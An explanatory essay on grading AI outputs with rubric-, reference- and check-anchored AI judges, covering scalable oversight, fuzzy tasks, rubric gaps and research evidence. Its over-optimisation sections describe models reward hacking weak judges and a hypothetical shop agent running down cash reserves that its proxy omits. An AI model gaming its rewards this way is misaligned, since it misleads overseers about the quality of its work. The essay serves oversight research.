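# Grading AI on tasks that rubric and reference writers cannot judge

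## How rubrics and reference answers anchor an AI judge

An AI judge is a language model that scores another model's output. Developers use AI judges to compare finished systems and to provide the signal a model learns from during training, because these judges are much cheaper and faster than human graders. They work fairly well in place of human graders on ordinary chat tasks. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of judges for a dental coaching system, cites earlier work in which strong judges agreed with human preferences over 80% of the time.

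For harder material, developers often anchor the judge to a rubric, reference answer, or verifiable check fixed beforehand. A rubric is a written list of criteria, usually weighted, that the judge checks one by one. A reference answer is one written in advance that the judge treats as correct. A verifiable check is a mechanical test of the output, such as a unit test for a program or a proof checker for mathematics. Grounded grading is grading by an AI judge with any of these anchors. The writer is the person or model that produces the rubric or reference answer.

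Grading against a rubric or reference answer assumes that its writer knows what a good answer contains. That assumption is safer for a textbook question in medicine than for research judgement, strategy that plays out over years, or a problem that nobody has solved. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for supervising AI systems on tasks where the systems may exceed their supervisors, and for the methods proposed to do this.

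### One training step

Rubric-based training is a form of reinforcement learning, in which each of a model's outputs gets a numerical reward and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward outputs more likely. In each step, the model answers a prompt several times. The judge receives the prompt, the rubric and one of the answers, and decides whether the answer meets each criterion. A formula turns these verdicts into a score, which serves as the reward, and the algorithm updates the model using the scores of all the answers.

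The model under training does not see the rubric. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, for instance, the rubrics come from about 100,000 scientific and technical documents, and only the judge has access to that material. The judge is frozen, meaning its parameters do not change during training.

The usual formula is the one that Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, set out:

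$$r(x,\hat{y}) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j \, c_j(x,\hat{y})}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Here x is the prompt, ŷ is the answer, k is the number of criteria, and w_j is the weight of criterion j. The value of c_j is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 otherwise. The score is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. With positive weights it runs from 0 to 1, and dividing by the sum of the weights keeps scores comparable between a rubric of seven criteria and one of twenty.

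Suppose a multiple-choice question asks which scan is most sensitive for stones in the ureter, the tube between kidney and bladder, and the correct option is (B), a helical CT without contrast dye. The four criteria below follow samples in the study by Gunjal and colleagues and use its weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones and 0.3 for optional ones. Answer 1 names the scan and explains why it works, but omits the letter. Answer 2 gives the scan and the letter without an explanation. Answer 3 argues for ultrasound but then picks (B).

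| Criterion | Weight | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies non-contrast helical CT as the most sensitive scan | 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Mentions that the CT needs no contrast | 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Explains that the scan detects stones of varying size and composition | 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| States "The final answer is (B)" | 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Score (satisfied weight divided by 3.0) | | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.10 |

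Gunjal and colleagues update the model with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), an algorithm that compares each answer's score with the others in its group. The mean of the three scores is 0.59. Subtracting the mean from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives about +0.89, +0.51 and −1.40, so GRPO makes answers like the first two more likely and answers like the third less likely. If all three had scored 0.90, the model would have learned nothing from this comparison.

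### Reference answers and verifiable checks

A reference answer does the same job with less structure. The judge reads the prompt, the reference and the new answer, then scores how well the new answer compares, say from 1 to 10. For the question about stones, the reference might be two sentences that name the CT and explain the choice. Nobody has to list criteria, but the judge must decide which differences from the reference matter. Older automatic metrics, which counted the words an output shared with the reference, already had this weakness. Wolfe points out in *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* that an open-ended question has many good answers, so an output that differs from the reference is not necessarily bad.

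A verifiable check can replace the judge with a program that runs the test cases or checks the final number and gives a reward of 1 or 0. Gunjal and colleagues treat this as a special case of their formula, in which the rubric has one criterion, an exact match or a passed test, with a weight of 1. Developers value these checks because a fixed rule is harder for a model to exploit than another model's judgment, and Wolfe credits training on them with much of the recent progress in reasoning models.

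The drawback is that a check covers only what a program can test. A script that looks for "The final answer is (B)" would give Answer 1 no marks and Answer 3 full marks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, notes that a reward for the final answer carries no information about the reasoning that led to it. The survey describes rubrics that penalise spurious steps in mathematical solutions even when the result is right. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) combines criteria that a program can verify with criteria that need a judge, and gives priority to the first kind, which leaves the model less room to exploit the judge.

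### Why judges need an anchor

A capable AI judge told only to rate the answer often does well on questions it could answer itself, but it is less reliable on the rest. Wolfe's list of known biases in AI judges includes difficulty evaluating responses to prompts the judge cannot itself solve, and a tendency to score longer responses higher. Judges without a reference also tend to give wrong answers too much credit, according to *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), a study of short-answer grading. Such errors inflate benchmark scores, and they do more damage in training, because the model learns to produce whatever earned the credit.

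A reference answer supplies knowledge that the grader lacks, whether the grader is a human or an AI. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of question answering on statutes, two of its authors independently rated GPT-4o's answers using the official answer and the relevant legal documents. They considered specialised legal expertise unnecessary under those conditions, and their ratings agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, on which 1 is perfect). The AI judge reached the same verdict as the human raters in 88.3% of cases. It was stricter in 10.8%, rejecting an answer that the humans accepted, often one that was correct but underspecified, and it accepted an answer that they rejected in only 0.9%.

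This kind of agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since two people who read the same faulty reference would agree just as well. But it does show how much less a judge has to work out independently when given a sound anchor.

### The Rubrics as Rewards study

Gunjal and colleagues, most of them at the data company Scale AI, tested whether rubrics improve training as well as grading. They assembled about 20,000 prompts in medicine and about 20,000 in science, each with a reference answer. Language models wrote the rubrics from the reference answers, GPT-4o for medicine and o3-mini for science, with instructions to produce 7 to 20 criteria per prompt. The rubrics contain essential, important and optional criteria, as well as "pitfalls", which are common mistakes that an answer earns credit for avoiding.

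The model under training was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. It gave 16 answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini judged them. Gunjal and colleagues compared several sources of reward:

- Direct-Likert: the judge sees only the prompt and the answer, and gives a mark from 1 to 10.
- Reference-Likert: the judge also sees the reference answer.
- Predefined rubric: the judge applies the same few generic criteria (correct, complete, concise, useful) to every prompt.
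- Explicit aggregation: the judge checks each criterion of a prompt-specific rubric separately, and the formula above produces the score.
- Implicit aggregation: the judge reads the whole prompt-specific rubric and gives a single mark from 1 to 10.

Gunjal and colleagues tested the resulting models on two benchmarks. *HealthBench* consists of 5,000 health conversations with 48,562 grading criteria written by 262 physicians. GPQA-Diamond consists of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. In the final version of the study, presented at ICLR 2026, they report that the best rubric method beat Direct-Likert by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond. An earlier version reported 28% and 13%, and those figures still circulate. These are all relative improvements, so 7% means 7% of the baseline's score, not seven percentage points.

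The comparison with Reference-Likert was much closer. Rubrics matched or slightly exceeded it, which suggests that much of the gain comes from giving the judge the answer in some form, and less from the checklist format. The best method was also the implicit one, in which the judge never used the formula. The HealthBench result should be discounted somewhat, because HealthBench itself grades with rubrics and an AI judge, which may favor a model trained on rubric scores. GPQA-Diamond does not resemble the training in this way, and the gain there is smaller.

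### What the writer knows and what the judge can apply

Grounded grading depends on the writer's knowledge of what good work in the domain looks like and the judge's ability to apply what the writer wrote. Gunjal and colleagues ran separate experiments on a subset of 1,000 HealthBench conversations, varying one of these factors while holding the other roughly constant.

The trained model scored modestly higher when the rubric writer could see the reference answers. Its score was 35.9% when o3-mini wrote the rubrics with the references and 32.4% when o3-mini wrote them without. GPT-4o, a stronger model, wrote the best rubrics without references, but the model trained with them scored only 34.2%.

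Gunjal and colleagues trained models with four different judge models. The trained models scored between 22.0% and 25.4% without rubrics, and between 25.0% and 27.9% with them. Scores rose most with the smallest judge, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, from 22.0% to 26.7%. A rubric reduces what the judge has to know, because its criteria are meant to be self-contained, so that a reader without expertise could check each one. The rubric's writer has to supply that knowledge instead. Scale AI's own summary, *Rubrics as Rewards*, describes the human role as moving from labelling preferences to designing the evaluation criteria.

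However good the rubric, the judge still has to apply it correctly. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) compared AI judges with expert graders on students' mathematical solutions. The experts consistently enforced the milestones that the rubric required, while the AI judges tended to be lenient when a solution took a plausible approach or reached the correct result. In two of the cases that the study examines, the judge identified the student's key error but didn't deduct as many points for it as the rubric required.

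A judge may also ignore the reference answer. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced correct reference answers with incorrect ones and measured whether judges still graded by them. Reliability dropped sharply across a broad set of models because the judges relied on what they had learned in training and disregarded references that conflicted with it. Common changes to the prompt did not fix this. Such a judge will sometimes credit a right answer that a wrong reference contradicts, but its scores can't be counted on to follow the reference.

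### Over-optimisation

The score in training is a proxy reward, a stand-in for the quality that developers want. Early in training, the two tend to rise together. Over-optimisation is the point after which the proxy reward keeps rising while true quality falls. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) traces this finding to work by Gao and colleagues on learned reward models, which are trained to predict human preferences, and reports that the same divergence appears late in rubric-based training. It proposes dropping a random fraction of the criteria at every step, so that the model cannot easily earn reward with a fixed template.

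Measuring over-optimisation requires a separate judge that was not used in training. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models against one judge, then evaluated them with a panel of three frontier models from different families. On medical and scientific tasks, training against weak judges raised the proxy reward, but these gains did not carry over to the panel's scores. Stronger judges substantially reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. They calibrated the panel against human experts, criterion by criterion, but its members are still language models, and the study does not rule out errors they share with the training judges.

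## What a writer must be able to do

A stronger judge applies a rubric more faithfully, but that only helps if the rubric is right. Whether it is right depends on the writer's competence, which consists of four separate abilities:

- producing a good answer
- recognising a good answer when someone else presents it
- stating in advance what makes an answer good
- knowing when one's own judgement is unreliable

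The writer of a reference answer must be able to produce a good answer, or at least recognise one from another source. The writer of a rubric must be able to say what makes an answer good before seeing the answers that the judge will grade. Both writers should also know when to leave the job to someone else.

### How the abilities come apart

People often recognise answers that they could not have found. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Kahneman and Klein give an example from a creativity test that asks for a single word that goes with three others. Few people quickly find the word for "dive", "light" and "rocket", but everyone accepts "sky" once they hear it. They make the same point about chess. Fischer and Kasparov saw patterns that other grandmasters could not find on their own, but the weaker players could see that an idea was sound when someone led them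 through it.

A mathematician who can prove a theorem by one method may be unable to follow a correct proof that uses tools from another field. As a reference writer, this mathematician could supply a sound answer and still misjudge a good answer that differs from it.

Other experts know the right answer but can't say how they reached it. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but could not at first explain how. Researchers interviewed them about specific incidents and identified a range of cues, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A nurse asked to write a rubric before the interviews might have left out the cues she used, or copied the adult signs from a textbook.

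A person can also state a standard without being able to apply it. Someone who cannot check a single step of a proof can still write that each step must follow from the earlier ones. Even experts may apply their own standards poorly. In a 1970 study that Kahneman and Klein cite, Goldberg had 29 clinicians diagnose patients as psychotic or neurotic from a personality test. For each clinician, he fitted a formula that estimated how much weight the clinician gave each of the test's 11 scales. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated because, unlike the clinicians, they weighted the scales the same way every time.

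This is a good argument for rubrics, which are also weighted formulas. But Goldberg derived his weights statistically from hundreds of profiles and had independent diagnoses to test them against. A rubric writer usually has to think up the criteria and weights.

People who have the other abilities may still lack the ability to spot their own errors. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. When asked for the price of the ball, about half of the students at universities such as MIT, Princeton and Harvard gave the wrong answer, typically 10 cents. They could easily have worked out the right answer, 5 cents, and checking takes seconds, but the wrong one felt right. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure that he could predict how well each would do. He still felt sure after statistics from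 the training school showed that his assessments had negligible validity. Correct and incorrect intuitions feel the same, so a writer's confidence in a rubric is weak evidence that the rubric is good.

A family doctor who refers a patient to a specialist has the opposite profile. The doctor cannot make the diagnosis, but knows it.

The same distinctions apply when the writer is a model. In experiments by Gunjal and colleagues, o3-mini wrote more useful rubrics when it could see the reference answers, which suggests that a model, too, can better describe what makes an answer good when it already has a good answer.

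### Why a task can be hard to check

People call a task hard to check for at least six different reasons, and only some of them have to do with competence.

Some tasks are hard to grade only because checking them takes a long time. Verifying every statement in an essay may take longer than writing the essay, but a competent person can do it. *benchmarking real work* (2026), a proposal for testing AI systems on software engineering, tries to reduce this time by turning engineers' everyday work into test tasks. An engineer who has just done the work can grade an AI system's attempt much faster than someone who starts from scratch. A rushed expert may write a rubric as bad as a novice's, but paying for more of the expert's time would fix that.

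Other tasks are slow to resolve. Researchers know how to test whether a new diet benefits the general population, but the trial would take years. If the rubric is due next week, the writer must guess the result, and no one may be able to guess it well.

On contested tasks, capable people want different things from an answer. Two editors may prefer different drafts of an obituary without either being mistaken, and a rubric written by one of them records that editor's preference. Disagreement can also mean that nobody involved knows the answer. The two situations are easy to confuse because the experts give different marks in both.

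Some qualities are hard to put into words, so a writer cannot capture them in a rubric, but a rater may still be able to judge them. The neonatal nurses, for example, could presumably have assessed a colleague's diagnosis before they could explain their own.

When nobody knows the answer to a problem, a writer cannot supply a reference answer but may still be able to provide a way to check proposed ones. Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*, gives the example of finding the smallest hexagon that will hold 11 unit hexagons. A grader can confirm that a proposed arrangement fits and measure whether its outer hexagon is smaller than the previous record, without knowing the best arrangement. This check can rank proposals, but it does not show that the top one is the best possible.

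Finally, a writer may not understand a task well enough to recognise a good answer, even with plenty of time and money. More resources then help only if they provide a better writer or a method that makes the answer easier to judge.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Researchers usually sort tasks more coarsely than this. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk on supervising AI systems on hard tasks, Leike (2024) discusses "fuzzy" tasks that might not have one crisp, correct answer. His examples include deciding which of two responses is better and whether an AI agent harmed a human somewhere in a long series of actions. He assumes that a true answer exists but that supervisors usually cannot access it.

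Leike developed the distinction in an essay later that year. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, adopts it and places tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Crisp tasks, such as proving a mathematical result or writing the code for an experiment, have clear evaluation criteria, and experts reliably agree on the correct answers. Fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lack clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about them.

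A writer can sometimes judge a task even when its criteria are hard to specify. People can easily say whether a picture contains a bus, for example, though it is hard to specify exactly what makes something a bus. Bowkis and colleagues contrast such cases with a narrower class, "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", which they define as tasks without clear evaluation criteria on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They place many research tasks in this class, and argue that errors on them could go undetected when AI systems do research on AI safety.

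Averaging the marks of many raters cancels out most random errors, but not systematic ones. If the raters share an error, adding more of them only makes the wrong mark look more certain. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, the medium through which light supposedly travelled. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted it despite the lack of evidence, so polling more of them would not have helped. They gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's 1905 paper on special relativity.

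Whether a task is hard to supervise also depends on the supervisor. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing oversight methods on tasks that a domain expert can judge easily but a non-expert cannot, so that the expert's verdict can serve as the correct answer. This relative definition of difficulty is more useful for rubrics because it applies to a particular writer.

Whether a task is crisp or fuzzy, however, does not determine whether a writer is competent to judge it. A difficult proof is crisp, but most people can't check it. The definition of "fuzzy" also combines being hard to describe with being open to disagreement, and these often occur separately. For example, people find it hard to say what a bus looks like, but they rarely disagree about whether they are looking at one.

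### When to trust a writer's intuition

A writer facing a fuzzy task has to rely partly on intuition. Kahneman and Klein set two conditions for trusting it. First, the environment must be regular enough to provide valid cues, meaning observable signs with a stable relationship to what happens next. Second, the person must have had enough practice and good feedback to learn those cues.

Burning buildings and sick infants meet the first condition, because there are probably early signs that a floor will collapse or that an infection is developing. Share prices do not, because they would already reflect any public information that could predict them. Long practice therefore helps a fire commander much more than it helps a stock trader.

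People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early 20th-century physician who often had hunches about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He tested these hunches by feeling the patients' tongues without washing his hands in between, so he infected them and his predictions came true.

A physician who writes a rubric about a common infection has probably seen many cases and learned how they turned out, but may have no such experience of a rare disease. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and regard it as the rule among professionals. Auditors, for instance, may be good with hard data such as accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. A developer therefore learns less from a writer's qualifications than from the writer's record on the specific kind of task.

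Writing rubrics is also a skill of its own, and writers may get poor feedback on it. A writer may never find out what the trained model learned from the rubric, or whether the answers that scored well were useful to anyone. Comments from other writers show only whether they agree. If the developer then evaluates the model with the same rubric, high scores will seem to confirm that the rubric was good.

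The two conditions concern intuition, so they are little help in assessing a writer who can derive the answer step by step. Kahneman and Klein also acknowledge that much of the research on skilled intuition relies on peers to identify experts. This makes the research poorly suited to finding errors that a whole profession shares.

### The verification gap

The verification gap is the difference between how hard an answer is to check and how hard it is to produce. Wei calls this asymmetry of verification. A sudoku takes a long time to solve and almost no time to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. Some answers are harder to check than to produce. For example, someone can propose a new diet in one sentence, but scientists would need years to evaluate it.

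People who hope to supervise AI systems on hard tasks often rely on the idea that evaluation should be easier than generation. Leike describes this idea as a common theme of scalable oversight and claims that it holds for AI safety research in particular. If he is right, writers can usefully supervise a system that produces better work than they could, as long as they can still recognise good work.

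Work done beforehand can make answers easier to check. An answer key makes it trivial to check the final answer to a competition problem, and good test cases let a programmer check a solution without reading the code. Reference answers and verifiable checks make grading easy because someone has already done the difficult part. If that person made a mistake, graders will repeat it each time they use the answer or check.

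Wei proposes a "verifier's law", according to which the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI to do it, in direct proportion. He lists five properties that make a task verifiable:

- everyone agrees on what good solutions are
- a check takes seconds
- many checks can run at once
- the result of a check tracks the quality of the solution closely
- solutions to one problem can be ranked by quality, and not just marked right or wrong

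His main evidence is that most proposed AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI systems have so far solved them. But he notes that it would be hard for a benchmark without the first four properties to become popular. The record therefore contains few hard-to-verify tasks for comparison, and it can't establish anything as exact as proportionality.

The difference between how models perform on research and on engineering gives the claim some further support. According to *three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, frontier models seem to struggle to carry out novel research from start to finish, although the best of them can do impressive engineering, such as moving a large software project to another programming language in a week. The post says the standard explanation is that training favours tasks on which good and bad outputs are easy to tell apart. Research also differs from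 engineering in other ways, so this evidence is suggestive at most. Leike's later essay *Alignment is not solved* says that fuzzy tasks, such as applying research taste, could become the bottleneck in automating research.

Wei calls the first of his properties "objective truth" but defines it as agreement, and people can agree on something false. A task where they do might be easy to train on, but the model would learn the shared mistake.

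### Five cases

The table applies the four abilities to five tasks, each with a plausible writer. In the hypothetical chess case, an engine gives up a piece and strong human players unanimously call this a mistake, but the move wins.

| Task and writer | Can produce a good answer | Can recognise one | Can state what makes it good | Knows when unreliable | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
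| Long division, by an adult with pencil and paper | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| Saying whether a picture contains a bus, by anyone who can see it | Yes | Yes | Poorly | Mostly | Words |
| The engine's sacrifice, by chess masters | No | No | Only that it should win | No | Understanding |
| A proof in an unfamiliar field, by a mathematician | No | No | In general terms | Yes | Understanding |
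| A ten-year plan, by an experienced executive | Unclear | Not in advance | Partly | Often not | Delay and unpredictability |

Any anchor works for long division. For the bus, a reference answer of "yes" or "no" works better than a rubric, because a train would also meet criteria such as wheels, windows and rows of seats.

Neither the mathematician nor the chess masters can judge the answer in front of them, but the mathematician knows this and can pass the proof to a specialist or ask for a version that a proof checker can read. The masters would confidently write a criterion against giving up a piece for no visible gain, and a model trained on their rubric would learn to avoid the winning move. Yet the masters meet both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions, since chess is highly regular and every game provides feedback. Those conditions can identify people who have learned from experience,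 but no amount of experience guarantees that what they learned applies to moves that humans have never understood. Someone can test the move without relying on the masters' opinion by playing the position out many times with strong engines on both sides and counting the wins.

Nobody can replay a ten-year plan like this. The executive can say what the plan should achieve, but has seen few such plans through to the end and has little basis for saying which early decisions will achieve it. Waiting ten years for the outcome would be of limited help, because luck can make a sound plan fail or a poor one succeed. The wait would produce one noisy grade, too late to be useful for the model.

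## Failures and qualities the rubric does not list

Rubric-based training rewards a model only for qualities the rubric lists, and the judge has no reason to deduct marks for faults the rubric leaves out. Rubric writers omit criteria for three reasons.

Take a doctor who writes a rubric for answers to a parent whose baby has a fever.

- The doctor may forget to require a question about the baby's age, even though every doctor knows that fever is more dangerous in a newborn. This is a forgotten criterion.
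- An answer may tell the parent to go to hospital, but only after two pages about fluids and blankets. The doctor would notice the problem on reading the answer, but may not have thought of it beforehand. This is an unforeseen criterion.
- An answer may contain a fault that the doctor would not notice even on reading it. Doctors gave aspirin to feverish children for decades before studies around 1980 linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness. A doctor writing the rubric in 1960 would have seen nothing wrong with an answer that recommended aspirin. This is an unrecognised criterion.

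More time or a second reader will usually turn up forgotten criteria, and the writer tends to discover unforeseen criteria by reading actual outputs. Neither approach helps with unrecognised criteria. For example, a doctor who doesn't know that aspirin is the wrong treatment will approve every answer that recommends it, even after reading a hundred of them.

### How often criteria are missing

Researchers have counted missing criteria with RIFT, a taxonomy of rubric failures developed mainly at the data company Snorkel AI. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes its current version. In RIFT, a rubric has "missing criteria" if it omits a checkable requirement that the prompt implies.

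*Beyond Rubrics* (Yue, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied the taxonomy to rubrics written by a small model, Qwen3-8B. The same model used these rubrics on RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which a judge picks the best of several answers. Yue and colleagues sampled 200 failed judgements from each of the benchmark's domains and had another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, sort them by type. Missing criteria accounted for 34.2% of the sampled failures, and criteria that were too rigid or aimed at the wrong thing accounted for 24.1%.

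Yue and colleagues attribute these failures mainly to Qwen3-8B writing each rubric from the question alone, without seeing the answers. If so, it left out many criteria because it didn't foresee the need for them, not because it forgot them. The rubrics lowered the judge's accuracy from 57.0% to 50.6%, and telling the judge to treat them only as a reference did not solve the problem. But the sample contains only failures, so it doesn't show how many rubrics lack a criterion overall.

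Rubrics written by human experts seem to have gaps too. *Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026) examined *HealthBench Professional*, a set of 525 medical conversations with criteria that physicians wrote. GPT-5.4 found a missing criterion in 97.7% of the conversations, and a majority of five AI judges found one in 89.1%.

I would not read much into the exact figures. The benchmark has 1,135 criteria, or about two per conversation, so the physicians presumably listed only what mattered most. The five judges also disagreed widely about which rubrics had which faults, and no human checked their labels. In a separate test, Aich and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a mix of intact and deliberately damaged rubrics. It recognised only 18% of the intact ones as healthy, which suggests AI judges find faults in rubrics too readily.

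Reviewing a rubric line by line may not reveal what is missing. Aich and colleagues deleted half the criteria from each of 60 expert-written rubrics, then had a panel of simulated experts rate whether each remaining criterion was essential. The average rating stayed about as high, because the remaining criteria were as essential as before. A reviewer who only asks whether each criterion belongs can therefore approve a rubric that is missing half its criteria. To find the missing ones, the reviewer has to work out independently what a good answer needs.

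### Qualities that people recognise but do not list

Teachers faced the problem of unforeseen criteria long before AI developers did. Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, argues that criteria fixed in advance cannot determine how good a complex piece of student work is. He contrasts analytic grading, in which the grader scores each preset criterion and combines the scores, with holistic grading, in which the grader judges the work as a whole, then explains the judgement.

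Under analytic grading, an essay can do well on every criterion and still seem mediocre to an experienced grader, or it can be brilliant for a reason nobody thought to list. The grader must then either ignore what makes the essay good or bad, or depart from the rubric. Adding a criterion fixes that case, but the next essay may have a different strength or flaw that the rubric omits.

Sadler's argument shows that a rubric and an overall judgement can disagree, but not that the overall judgement is always better. A holistic grader may be wrong, or may be reacting to fluent prose. Preset criteria restrain such reactions and leave a record of why each essay got its mark.

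Shankar and colleagues (2024) observed a similar problem among developers writing criteria for language-model outputs. The developers needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading changed their minds about the criteria. Shankar and colleagues call this "criteria drift". Some criteria seemed to depend on the particular outputs a developer saw, so more thought at the outset would not have produced them. The study was small and qualitative, and it shows that criteria change but not that they improve.

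*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared rubrics with overall judgements on 30 legal tasks, such as drafting counterarguments to a brief or revising a contract clause in a client's favour. The tasks came from BigLaw Bench, a private collection owned by the legal AI company Harvey. Legal experts wrote the rubrics and other legal experts reviewed them, so forgotten criteria should have been fairly rare. The rubrics also penalised faults such as invented facts and irrelevant material.

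Yang and colleagues varied the prompt to have Claude Opus 4.6 produce work at three quality levels for each task. Practising attorneys then gave 1,539 rubric scores and made 1,530 pairwise comparisons, choosing the better of two pieces of work each time. Yang and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation to measure how well each method recovered the intended order of the three levels. A task scores 1 if the order is perfect and 0.5 if two neighbouring levels are swapped. Random orderings average 0.

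Agreement with the order that the prompts were meant to produce averaged 0.908 for the pairwise comparisons and 0.150 for the rubric scores. The comparisons also took less than half the time, and AI graders showed the same pattern. The study did not have an independent expert ranking to check either method against.

The gap is smaller for single judgements. Individual comparisons matched the intended order 66.9% of the time, and the equivalent figure for rubric scores was 54.2%. Guessing would give 50%. Pooling about 50 judgements of each type per task produced an almost perfect ordering from the attorneys' moderately accurate comparisons, but it helped much less with their rubric scores, which were only slightly better than chance.

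*SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, raises two objections. Nobody had checked the rubrics against graded answers, so they may have been poor. The prompts also made an answer better or worse in every respect at once, so an attorney could rank the levels from a general impression. Real answers often differ in which issues they cover, which rubrics are designed to detect. On US exams, an AI judge that used a rubric to compare answers did no better than one that used it to score each answer separately.

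I think the second objection is a good reason not to expect a gap this large elsewhere. But a good rubric should easily rank an answer above one that is worse in every respect, and these rubrics mostly failed to do so. We can't tell from the study how much of this failure came from missing criteria and how much from bad weights or inconsistent scoring.

Comparisons also have a drawback, because a ranking shows which answer the attorneys preferred but not why. A developer therefore cannot easily turn it into criteria for the next task or audit it later.

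### Rubrics compared with written feedback

If rubric writers only need to see outputs to write a good rubric, then revising the rubric after seeing them should work well. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, tested this on plans for AI alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems act as intended. Claude Haiku 4.5 received research proposals and wrote a plan of about 1,000 words for the best first experiment. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, stood in for the human expert.

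Training Haiku directly on the scores from Opus raised those scores by 18 points, which Ye and Benton treat as the attainable gain. But direct training requires a huge number of expert judgements, so they tried to get the same result using a second copy of Haiku as the grader, with much less help from Opus.

With the grading prompt written for Opus and no further tuning, the Haiku grader recovered 39% of the gain. Opus then wrote a rubric after seeing ten plans, its own assessments of them and Haiku's assessments. It repeated this during training so that the rubric could address new faults. The rubrics recovered about 35% of the gain, and performance barely rose after the first round. Writing a separate rubric for each proposal brought no improvement.

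Fine-tuning the grader, which means training it further on examples, worked much better. After training on Opus's full written feedback, the Haiku grader recovered the whole gain. It needed about a tenth as many expert judgements as direct training, but roughly three times as many as the rubrics.

Opus had seen the plans, so a lack of examples is probably not the main reason the rubrics did poorly. Opus may have been unable to condense its judgement into a list of criteria, or the list may have been good and Haiku unable to apply it. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because fine-tuning changes the grader itself.

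A parallel experiment on short stories offers some evidence that the expert's reasons matter. Ye and Benton trained one grader on only the expert's numerical scores, and the story-writing model over-optimised against it within 200 steps of every update. Graders trained on the written reasoning were much more robust. The rubrics beat the untuned prompt here, by 35% to 8%, so the tie on research plans may be partly because Haiku could already grade those plans well.

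Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice. More importantly, they measured quality by Opus's verdict. A grader that recovered the whole gain had learned to reproduce Opus's judgments, and a fault that Opus could not recognise would not have lowered any score. The experiment therefore covers forgotten and unforeseen criteria but cannot measure unrecognised ones.

### What optimising an incomplete list can do

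Omitting a criterion matters little if the omitted quality stays where it was. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove when it will instead collapse. They describe the world by L attributes that a person cares about, written s = (s₁, …, s_L). Three things limit what can happen:

- The person's utility U(s) is continuous and rises whenever any attribute rises.
- Resources are limited. A state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C is continuous and also rises with every attribute.
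- Each attribute i has a floor bᵢ, below which it cannot fall.

"Consequences of Misaligned AI" models an agent that maximises a proxy for a person's utility. The proxy rises with some of the attributes the person values and ignores at least one. The paper's first theorem states that if the agent settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the agent could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy, and raise the proxy further, so the state would not be final.

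Ending at the floor may be harmless, so the second theorem concerns how bad the result can get. It requires that, for every utility level u, the set

$$\{s : C(s) \le 0 \ \text{ and } \ U(s) \ge u\}$$

is compact. Here this means that no attribute can run off to plus or minus infinity while the state remains feasible and worth at least u. Under this condition, for any incomplete proxy and any u, however low, there is a threshold for each omitted attribute. If that attribute's floor lies below the threshold, full optimisation pushes utility down to u or lower. The converse also holds. Without compactness, one can construct an incomplete proxy that the agent optimises fully while utility keeps returning to some fixed level.

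Suppose an AI agent runs a shop, and a rubric rewards growth g but omits cash reserves c. The owner's utility is U = 4g + c. Growth becomes steadily more expensive, under the constraint 2^g + c ≤ 20. The agent spends everything available on growth, so c = 20 − 2^g.

| Growth (the proxy) | Cash reserves (omitted) | Owner's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 19 |
| 1 | 18 | 22 |
| 2 | 16 | 24 |
| 3 | 12 | 24 |
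| 4 | 4 | 20 |
| 5 | −12 | 8 |
| 6 | −44 | −20 |
| 7 | −108 | −80 |
| 10 | −1,004 | −964 |

In the mild case, the bank refuses any payment that would leave less than 4 in the account. The agent stops at a growth of 4, and the owner ends with a utility of 20, up from 19 at the start but below the peak of about 24. The only harm from optimising the wrong target is that the owner misses part of the possible gain.

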